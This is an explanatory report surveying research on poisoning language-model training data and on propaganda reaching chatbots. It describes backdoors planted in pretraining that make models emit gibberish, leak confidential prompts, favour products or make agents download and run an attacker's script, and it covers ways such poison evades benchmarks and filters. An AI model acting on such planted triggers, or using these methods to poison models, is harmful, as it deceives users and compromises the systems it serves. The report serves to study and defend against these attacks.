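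When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the attack success rate fell slowly over the next few thousand updates. Three models that had all started near 100% declined at different speeds, and the one that dropped fastest at first later had a higher rate than another. The team had too few cases to say why. Some clean training can even help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Right after poisoning, phrases that looked like the trigger sometimes also made the models switch to German, but this mostly stopped after a little clean training.

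### Where the figure of 250 applies

The press soon reported the finding in broader terms. Nolan (2025), in *Fortune*, reported that a very small number of files could teach a model to "behave in unexpected or harmful ways" when a trigger appeared. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* described the gibberish accurately but said the poison could disrupt models "regardless of their size". Even two of the study's own researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), used a similar phrase about model size in their short summary, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The experiments don't support the claim that 250 documents can plant whatever belief an attacker chooses, or the claim that this number is enough for every model.

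Making a model believe that the Mill Lane bridge is closed is different from giving it a backdoor that produces gibberish. An attacker would have to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, with no trigger, and compete with every other page that mentions the bridge. The experiments on the 72 models didn't test this. The number of documents needed also depends on the behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that 2,500 documents made an agent run a malicious command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. Anthropic described the original backdoors as simple and low-stakes, and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for more harmful behaviour.

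The claim about "any model" rests on tests of models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest of which was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dolma 3's final mixture is about 23 times larger than that, and 250 documents would make up 0.000007% of it. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on the whole mixture would take about 450 tokens per parameter, while the team never used more than 40. The number of poisoned documents needed barely changed over the range they tested, which is a good reason to expect it to stay low in somewhat larger models. It is weaker evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens, especially since training on clean data slowly erodes backdoors.

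The experiments also mostly stopped before post-training. In one test, the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This was an easy test for the defender because the examples countered exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know.

Even for gibberish, 250 short comments may be less effective than 250 documents. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, roughly 3% of the 420,000 in the original experiment. Souly and colleagues didn't test poison that short. If shorter passages are less effective, an attacker would have to try more pages than the 190,000 Graf and colleagues estimated.

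Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers because their main difficulty is getting any text into the corpus. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. But the finding undermines the idea that a corpus becomes safer as it grows. A larger crawl offers more places to plant text, and simple backdoors don't seem to require many more poisoned documents.

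### Damage to overall quality

Poison might also make a model slightly worse at everything, even when no trigger is present. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this separate question, and here the percentage does matter. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text containing different shares of poison, either gibberish or a switch into French. They then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained without poison. The harm approximately followed a power law:

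$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and $C$ is a constant. If the clean model's perplexity is 20 and the poisoned model's is 21, then $\Delta$ is 0.05, or 5%. The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the harm shrinks as the poison rate falls.

Simple theory predicts that $a$ should be 2. Imagine a model with one adjustable weight, and plot its loss (the average penalty) on clean text against that weight. The curve looks like a bowl, and training on clean text takes the weight to the bottom. Adding a little poison shifts the bottom sideways by an amount proportional to the poison rate, $\delta \approx -\varepsilon g/h$, where $g$ is the sideways pull of the poison and $h$ is the steepness of the bowl. Since the bowl is level at its lowest point, a small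 shift costs very little:

$$\text{rise in loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2 = \frac{g^2}{2h}\,\varepsilon^2$$

When the rise is small, it nearly equals $\Delta$. Halder and colleagues proved that the same result holds for any number of weights if the loss changes smoothly and training reaches a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction.

The exponents they fitted to real models weren't 2, or any other whole number, and they changed with model size and during training. In the account that Halder and colleagues give, the exponent starts near 1 in smaller models and falls towards 0 as training continues. In larger models it also starts near 1, but then rises to a fraction above 1. The practical difference is large, as the effect of cutting the poison to a tenth shows:

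| Exponent $a$ | Harm after a tenfold cut in poison |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/100 of what it was |
| 1.33 | about 1/22 |
| 1 | 1/10 |
| 0.5 | about 1/3 |
| 0 | unchanged |

A developer who expected an exponent of 2 would therefore overestimate how much quality a better filter could recover.

Halder and colleagues give two reasons for the lower exponents. First, real training doesn't end exactly at the bottom of the bowl for new text. The curve still slopes there, so a small shift does harm in direct proportion to its size, which gives an exponent of 1. Second, a real model has a great many directions in which the bowl is almost flat. Training moves slowly along these directions, and the longer it runs, the more of them the poison can affect. If the remaining error on clean text shrinks with training time $T$ as $T^{-\beta}$, and the influence of the poison grows as $T^{\gamma}$, the two effects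 balance at

$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

If $\beta$ is twice $\gamma$, for example, the exponent is 1.33. The researchers proved their exact results for a much simpler mathematical model and present the link to language models as a hypothesis. They found the nearly flat directions in a language model, but only in a small one with 168 million parameters.

They used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and they caution that the law may not hold at very low rates. The law therefore can't reliably predict the damage from 250 documents among billions of pages, but that damage is probably too small to notice. Souly and colleagues ran standard ability tests on a Pythia model trained on five batches of pure poison, about 5,000 examples, and then on some clean data. None of its scores differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point, so those scores alone would have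 given a developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

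## What planted text can make a finished model do

Nearly everyone who uses a language model uses one that has been through post-training, which might undo what an attacker planted. In experiments since 2024, post-training nearly erased some planted behaviours, left others intact, and in one case made a backdoor work far better.

### Four attacks on a chatbot

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested for the first time whether poison in pretraining data still affects a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the first version of Dolma, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. Then they turned each model into a chatbot by training it on clean data, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Both rounds included examples of safe behaviour.

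A chatbot receives every conversation in a fixed layout, with markers that separate the user's messages from its own. An outsider can't know which layout a future chatbot will use. The team therefore wrote the poison as imitation conversations in the layouts of five public models, and used a different layout for their own chatbots. They tried four attacks:

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Survived post-training |
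|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the confidential prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring one product, or one false answer, over another | No | Yes |

The gibberish backdoor survived almost perfectly. Some finished chatbots produced gibberish on every triggered prompt, and without the trigger their answers were as coherent as a clean model's. When the team trained more models with smaller amounts of this poison, the backdoor still clearly worked at 0.001% of the corpus, or a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. This fits what Souly and colleagues later found, that a gibberish backdoor failed with about 170,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000.

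The second backdoor would help an attacker copy a chatbot's system prompt. People can already extract such prompts from clean models with a cleverly worded request, so the team compared the backdoor with one of those requests. In the smallest model, the backdoor leaked slightly less of the prompt than the request did. In larger models it leaked more, and the gap widened when the attacker could try several times.

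The backdoor for harmful requests failed. A safety classifier detected no consistent difference between poisoned and clean chatbots, although the trigger often made the answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had only 5% of the training that the full versions received, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer when triggered. If so, a stronger model might still learn the backdoor. Planting a backdoor is much easier for an attacker who can reach the later stages of training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that safety training failed to remove backdoors they had planted by fine-tuning, a method Souly and colleagues later used to plant a similar backdoor.

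The last attack had no trigger. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, and planted answers that favoured one product or stated the wrong fact. They kept some questions out of the poisoned text for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more than clean models did. One chatbot answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both.

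Zhang and colleagues consider a poison rate of 0.1% practical. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the original OLMo models, and an attacker could poison 6.5% of it, or almost 0.3% of the corpus. But that attacker would have to make a well-timed edit to every article. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens in Dolma 3's final mixture, so the same calculation gives about 0.003%.

### An agent that runs an attacker's command

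An agent, a model whose output a computer carries out as commands, can do more damage than a chatbot that writes gibberish. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same planted command could do different things at different times.

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training data for all three was the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with up to 0.1% poison. The researchers then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, training them first on about 150,000 example answers, many of them terminal commands, then on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line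 tasks.

The team compared two ways to write the poison. A demonstration is a fake transcript in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration is an ordinary-looking document, such as a forum answer or a software changelog, that states as fact that the command is the right response to the trigger. For example, to teach a model to send drivers around the Mill Lane bridge, an attacker could plant either transcripts in which an assistant sends drivers the long way or council notices announcing the diversion.

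They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would need no access to the conversation.

The team tested each finished agent on about 1,000 requests that contained the trigger, running each request 32 times. They counted a request as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once, because a widely used agent would meet the trigger again and again. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus, the averages over three training runs were:

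| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, ordinary trigger | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Declarations, rare trigger | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Demonstrations, ordinary trigger | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Demonstrations, rare trigger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Counting single tries instead, the declarations succeeded 50.9% of the time in the largest model with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. If every request were equally likely to set off the backdoor, a 1.8% chance per try would produce at least one success in 32 tries on

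$$1-(1-0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the rare trigger worked fairly often on a few requests and hardly ever on the rest. Trying again would help an attacker less than the 32-try figure might suggest.

The scores behind these averages also varied widely between training runs. With declarations and the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents, which differed only in random seed, scored from 24.4% to 83.5%. All three agents of the largest size scored between 87.9% and 96.7%, and all three of the smallest size scored between 0.5% and 30.6%. The largest model was clearly more vulnerable than the smallest, but three runs per size are too few to show how steadily the risk rises in between.

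Post-training did not remove the strongest backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the backdoor worked on an average of 30.2% of requests before post-training and 92.0% after training on example answers. The rate barely changed during the remaining two stages. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't yet learned the conversation layout that the agent uses. The clean examples taught it to answer requests with commands, and it then applied this skill to the planted command.

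The team suggests that declarations work better because they teach a general association that clean training doesn't contradict, whereas demonstrations teach a response to a particular kind of conversation, and later conversations overwrite that response. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that file paths absent from the poisoned text triggered the backdoor as often as paths that appeared in it. Declarations may also be harder to filter out, because they look like ordinary technical writing and contain no conversation markers.

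The ordinary trigger's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because the two triggers were used in different kinds of requests. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is normal. The rare string appeared in unrelated requests, such as checking files or logs, and the team deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the type of request. To separate that effect from the trigger's, researchers would have to put the rare string in setup requests as well.

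Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On a test of terminal commands, the poisoned agents gave exactly the right command 11.5% of the time and the clean agent 11.9%. Without the trigger, the finished poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries, and clean models never produced it.

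Smaller amounts of poison were much less effective. The 2,500 documents that produced a 1.4% success rate contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments contained. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the finished agents never ran the command. However, their documents averaged only 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250.

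Some of the runs with less poison also don't fit the trend with size. For these, the team gave each model an amount of training data suited to its size. With the rare trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents produced success rates of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the rates should have been similar, and if larger models were always more vulnerable, the largest should have had the highest rate. But each figure comes from one training run, and runs varied so much in the main experiment that chance could explain the pattern.

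### Behaviour that never appears in the training text

In all of these experiments, someone could have found the planted behaviour by searching the corpus. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, though neither appeared in the training data.

The method works because two quite different texts can push a model's weights in similar directions during training. The team took an already trained model and worked out the direction in which the secret prompt and response would push it. Then they searched for other strings of tokens that would push it in nearly the same direction. In symbols, they looked for a text $x$ that maximises

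$$\cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{secret}},\ \nabla L(x)\big)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the list of how much the training penalty would change with each weight. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The team scattered the resulting texts through the data for a new model, which started from different random weights.

Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. Because the secrets were random tokens, the team could calculate how likely a clean model was to rank the right ones among its top predictions by luck. The chance of a clean model matching the results of a poisoned model with 1.4 billion parameters was about 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>. Smaller models learned the secrets less well, and ability tests showed no significant difference between poisoned and clean models.

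The purpose was to protect data. A publisher could add such texts to a dataset and later check whether a company had trained a model on that dataset. But the same method could plant harmful behaviour, and a developer who searched the corpus for that behaviour wouldn't find it.

For now, other checks would catch the poison easily. A standard quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality, and the published sample is a jumble of words and fragments, although Graf and colleagues describe the poison as benign-looking. The attacker must also train a comparable model first and know how the target model splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether the secrets survive post-training. They planted at most ten tokens per response, which is far short of planting a command or a false belief.

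### Medical misinformation

Many attackers would have no use for a trigger. Someone who wants people to distrust a vaccine, for example, needs the model to mislead ordinary users asking ordinary questions. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in *Nature Medicine*, tested this kind of poisoning by planting false medical articles in the Pile. A language model wrote the articles, and according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, it produced 150,000 of them within 24 hours.

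The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training text, and clinicians judged how harmful the resulting models' output was. TechSpot reported that these models spread more misinformation about the targeted subjects and also produced more harmful content about medical subjects that the poison had not targeted. This could make poison harder to find by its effects, because the errors may appear outside the subject of the planted text.

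The researchers then reduced the dose, in one experiment replacing a million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with misinformation about vaccines. According to the study, as quoted by Futurism, this took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at the same dose, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That share may include mistakes a clean model would also have made, so the 4.8% increase is the better measure of the poison's effect. The effect was modest, but it required no trigger and very little text.

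The NYU Langone researchers altered a copy of a public dataset and studied models trained on it. For Llama 2, they only estimated what an attack would take: 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 to generate, for the version with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data. The university hospital makes the attack sound more direct than it was by describing the researchers as injecting misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2".

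That estimate assumes that twenty times as much training data requires twenty times as many articles. An attacker might need far fewer if medical claims behave like the gibberish backdoor, but no one has shown that they do.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. These benchmarks are typically sets of exam questions spread across medicine, so false claims about one subject affect few of them. If 20 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines and the poison makes the model get two more of them wrong, its score falls by 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. The questions are also multiple choice, and a model that can pick the right answer from a list may still write something false when a patient asks an open question. The researchers proposed checking a model's answers against a database of medical relationships instead.

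Later work found that medical benchmarks can also fail to detect poisoning done after pretraining. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on poisoned medical data, and it scored about as well as before on these benchmarks.

### Brand preferences

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments reach a training corpus, also tested how such comments affect a model. They chose three pairs of competitors: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote short questions with answers favouring one company. They planted 40 of these in the training data and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens of Dolma 3's web text per parameter.

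For each test question, the team compared the probabilities that the model gave to two answers, identical except that the companies' names were swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the scores rose by this many percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size:

| Parameters | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
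| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The base models all shifted by about the same amount. Post-training, which used only clean example answers about chat and safety, removed more than half of the shift in the smallest model and about seven eighths of it in the largest. In the largest model, the amount of poison no longer made much difference. The remaining shift was 2.3 points with 0.001% poison and 2.6 points with 0.1%, which would be hard for any one user to notice.

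In the base models from these experiments, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift in preference much better than their percentage of the corpus does. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, 0.01% of its corpus, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on about the same number, 0.001% of its much larger corpus, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as many poisoned tokens, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points, respectively. These results suggest that the pattern Souly and colleagues found for gibberish extends to simple preferences, at least in small base models.

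The team also tried two less conspicuous versions of the poison, one that labelled each question and answer with a single letter and one that had no labels. Base models picked up the preference almost as strongly from both. After post-training, however, the unlabelled version had essentially no effect on the two largest models.

Zhang and colleagues had found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relationship to model size. They used the same 0.1% poison rate as Graf and colleagues, but different questions and post-training data. The planted opinions may therefore have nearly disappeared from Graf and colleagues' larger models because of how the poison was written or the chatbots were trained. It isn't safe to assume that post-training will remove a planted opinion from any large model.

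### Why larger models kept one behaviour and lost another

Larger models were better than smaller ones at retaining Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor but worse at retaining Graf and colleagues' brand preferences. The two studies overlap only slightly in model size, and nobody has tested both kinds of poison on the same models, so developers don't yet know which trend to expect.

One possible explanation is that a backdoor survives training on clean text because that text rarely contains its trigger, whereas any balanced answer to a request for a comparison weakens a preference between companies. If larger models learn more from each example, they should also lose the preference faster. But if this explanation were right, a rare trigger should protect a backdoor best, and in the agents the rare trigger did much worse than the ordinary one.

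Whether a backdoor survives post-training may depend more on what the model is trained to do than on whether the training data contains the trigger. Hu and colleagues trained their agents to answer requests with terminal commands, the skill the planted command needed. Zhang and colleagues trained their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which opposes a backdoor for answering them, and that backdoor disappeared. The gibberish backdoor fits this pattern less well. It survived almost perfectly even though every clean example trains a model to write sensibly, perhaps because the backdoor is so simple.

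The poison also differed in form. Graf and colleagues planted questions and answers, which resemble Hu and colleagues' demonstrations more than their declarations. The effect of demonstrations nearly vanished from the agents too, though the few successes still came mostly from the largest model. A closer comparison would plant ordinary articles stating that one company's cars are better, because questions and answers are not articles even with their labels removed.

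Hu and colleagues' poison was also far more varied. At 0.1%, it was about 500,000 documents on thousands of technical topics. Graf and colleagues drew all the poison for each model from 40 questions and answers, so the largest model must have seen each one roughly 25,000 times. A model might memorise 40 short texts without forming a preference that carries over to a new style of conversation. Deduplication would also make so much repetition hard to achieve.

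The amount of poison can't explain the opposite trends. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 million poisoned tokens, so extra poison can't be why the larger ones did better. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 million, 20 times as many as their smallest, but it kept less of the preference.

The amount does matter when judging how realistic each attack is. Percentages make some of these experiments look alike when they used very different quantities of text:

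| Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13-billion-parameter base model | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Strong |
| Agent command, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of requests, in 32 tries |
| Gibberish, finished chatbots | 1 million | 0.001% | Clearly present |
| Vaccine misinformation | 1 million | 0.001% | 4.8% more harmful content |
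| Brand preference, 1.3 billion parameters | 52 million | 0.1% | 2.6 points after post-training |
| Agent command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion parameters | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of requests, in 32 tries |

The agent that ran the command on 92.7% of requests, the most alarming result, was trained on about 240 times as much poison as the 250-document experiment used. If this backdoor depends on the poison's percentage of the training data, the same attack on Dolma 3's final mixture would take almost 6 billion tokens. If it depends on the absolute amount, 100 million tokens might be enough. The ordinary trigger failed in the two smaller models at 2,500 documents, and no one has tested it at amounts between that and the full 100 million tokens.

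Even 100 million tokens would be difficult to plant through comments. At about 50 tokens per comment, the finished corpus would have to contain two million planted comments. If each one had a 4% chance of getting through text extraction and filtering, an attacker would have to post about 50 million, before allowing for spam filters and moderators. Generating the text would be easy by comparison, and would cost less than $500 at the price TechSpot quotes for the medical articles.

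## Propaganda sites and other deliberate poisoning on the open web

In the experiments described so far, researchers poisoned their own copies of the training data. On the open web, the best-documented operation that may be aimed at language models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. Chatbots sometimes repeat its stories, but the evidence suggests they mostly find these stories through live search rather than having learned them in training.

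### A news network with almost no readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. It found that TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the sites. They only republish automatically translated material from Russian state media, such as RT and TASS, and from pro-Russian Telegram channels. Individual sites target particular countries or languages, or cover particular people, such as Emmanuel Macron. Nobody seems to check the translations. The Taiwanese site, for example, spelled BRICS as "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian abbreviation.

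The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The project counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published over 48 hours and scaled up the total. More than half of the 2,134 articles came from a single Serbian-language site, so a different sample could have given a very different figure. The sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the true figure is probably higher. Others have since repeated the estimate as the number of articles published in 2024, although the sample was from January and February 2025.

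Hardly anyone reads these articles. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer, and its 12 working accounts on X all followed each other. The sites have no search function and scrolling often fails, whereas RT's own website is well designed and easy to use.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's intended audience was probably software, including the crawlers that collect training data. It called the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". The network also used search engine optimisation to make its pages rank higher in search results, which suggested that its operators wanted crawlers to find the pages.

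This inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The project also suggested two other motives, which could operate at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people, news sites and Wikipedia editors come across the material, or to make a claim more believable by repeating it in many places. The project noted that the Pravda sites appeared in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT, but the wider network they belong to dates from 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

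John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who works as a propagandist in Moscow, made the plainest statement of intent at a meeting there in January 2025, when he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda network has spread his stories, but TigerWeb runs it, so his remark is evidence of one ally's hopes rather than the operators' own plans.

### How often chatbots repeat the stories

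NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran the first large test for *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its analysts asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, using three prompts for each story: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false story, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. When asked why Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as real, although Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine.

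The 34% figure is a poor measure of the network's influence. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false story, and some answers that cited the network debunked the story. At least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a story therefore had no such link. Some came from the two chatbots that don't cite sources. In other cases, the chatbot may have found the story elsewhere, since the network copies everything it publishes, or accepted the premise of the question. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and only added a caveat.

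Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On one day in April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned Kremlin claims that major media had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure claims in Pravda articles. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

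The team argues that Pravda citations result from data voids, subjects on which reputable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject has to use whatever it finds. All 34 citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure prompts, and none in answers about the widely debunked claims. The team reasons that if the network had influenced chatbots broadly, its sites should have turned up for all kinds of prompts.

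Data voids are compatible with grooming, although the researchers present them as an alternative. An operation that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many data voids, even if its operators aren't looking for them. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets data voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material regardless of whether Western media have covered the subject. Their argument concerns the operators' intentions, which make no difference to a user who asks about a subject that only Pravda covers.

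Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The other false answers may have come from other websites or from training, and the team says it can't rule out that the chatbots made them up. The study also used only 13 prompts, which is too few to give a reliable overall rate, however many times the team repeated them.

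### Search results and training data

News coverage often attributed what NewsGuard found to the chatbots' training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), for example, reported that Pravda articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". NewsGuard had written that the network was infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, although its report also discussed training.

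The dates show that at least some of the answers came from search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article of February 20, 2025, about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published its results two weeks later, far too soon for a new model to have been trained on the article. Alyukov and colleagues also based some of their prompts on Pravda articles that were only one or two months old. Neither team reported repeating the questions with search turned off.

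Search also gives propaganda an advantage unrelated to the quality of a model's training. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, points out that leading newspapers in democratic countries usually have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read. Newspapers that block crawlers to protect their income may therefore create a data void.

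Audits in 2026 found very different rates of propaganda in chatbots' answers, largely because they used different questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) was the largest study and found the lowest rate. Its system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and put them to five leading models. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. The best model depended on the measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

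The highest rate came from an audit of data voids alone. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of its answers, including answers that repeated it in order to question it. Claude, for example, said that Russia's defence ministry had reported capturing the village of Volnoye, and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes.

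The results of an audit by the British think tank Demos fall between these two extremes. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outlet that the European Union has sanctioned. About one answer in six supported the claims, and another 31% used them without naming their source.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Main result |
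|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 450 | 34% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, many of them obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, 27% as fact |
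| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and Ukraine news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

These figures suggest that people who ask ordinary questions about the war will rarely get propaganda, but those who ask about an obscure claim from a Russian website may well get it. The figures don't show a trend over time. Wording matters too. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, reports that in an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often in response to manipulatively worded questions as to neutral ones.

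A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving known propaganda sites, but this may not change the answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. Other sites often carry the same stories. For example, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted.

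### Propaganda in Common Crawl

To find out whether propaganda also reaches training data, researchers have to examine the data or the model's weights. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) tried both in April 2026 for *Pravda in the pipeline*. The team searched Common Crawl for pages from four operations, then gave the opening sentences of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, to see whether it would continue them word for word. They chose a base model because post-training can hide what a model has memorised.

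| Material | In Common Crawl | Test on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Most articles are too recent to test |
| RT article about US "biolabs" in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
| News site of Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No text reproduced |
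| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Empty pages | No text reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Some completed almost word for word |

The Pravda site makes crawling easy with a robots.txt file that points to a sitemap, a list of its pages for crawlers to follow. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl began to archive more of the site in late 2024 because the crawler had come to rate the domain more highly. Glassbridge's news pages are harder to archive, probably by accident. They load their text with a script, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive contains the pages without their articles.

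Forty thousand pages is a tiny share of the archive, about one page in 55,000 even if they were all in one crawl of 2.2 billion pages. At Dolma 3's overall rate of one page in eighty surviving filtering and deduplication, about 500 would remain. That is more than the 250 documents needed to plant a gibberish backdoor in one experiment. The experiment tested only triggered backdoors, not a model's ordinary answers about a subject such as Ukraine, although DFRLab cites it as evidence that so few documents can "compromise the answers" of large models. The risk is greater in languages with less text, where the same number of articles would make up a larger share.

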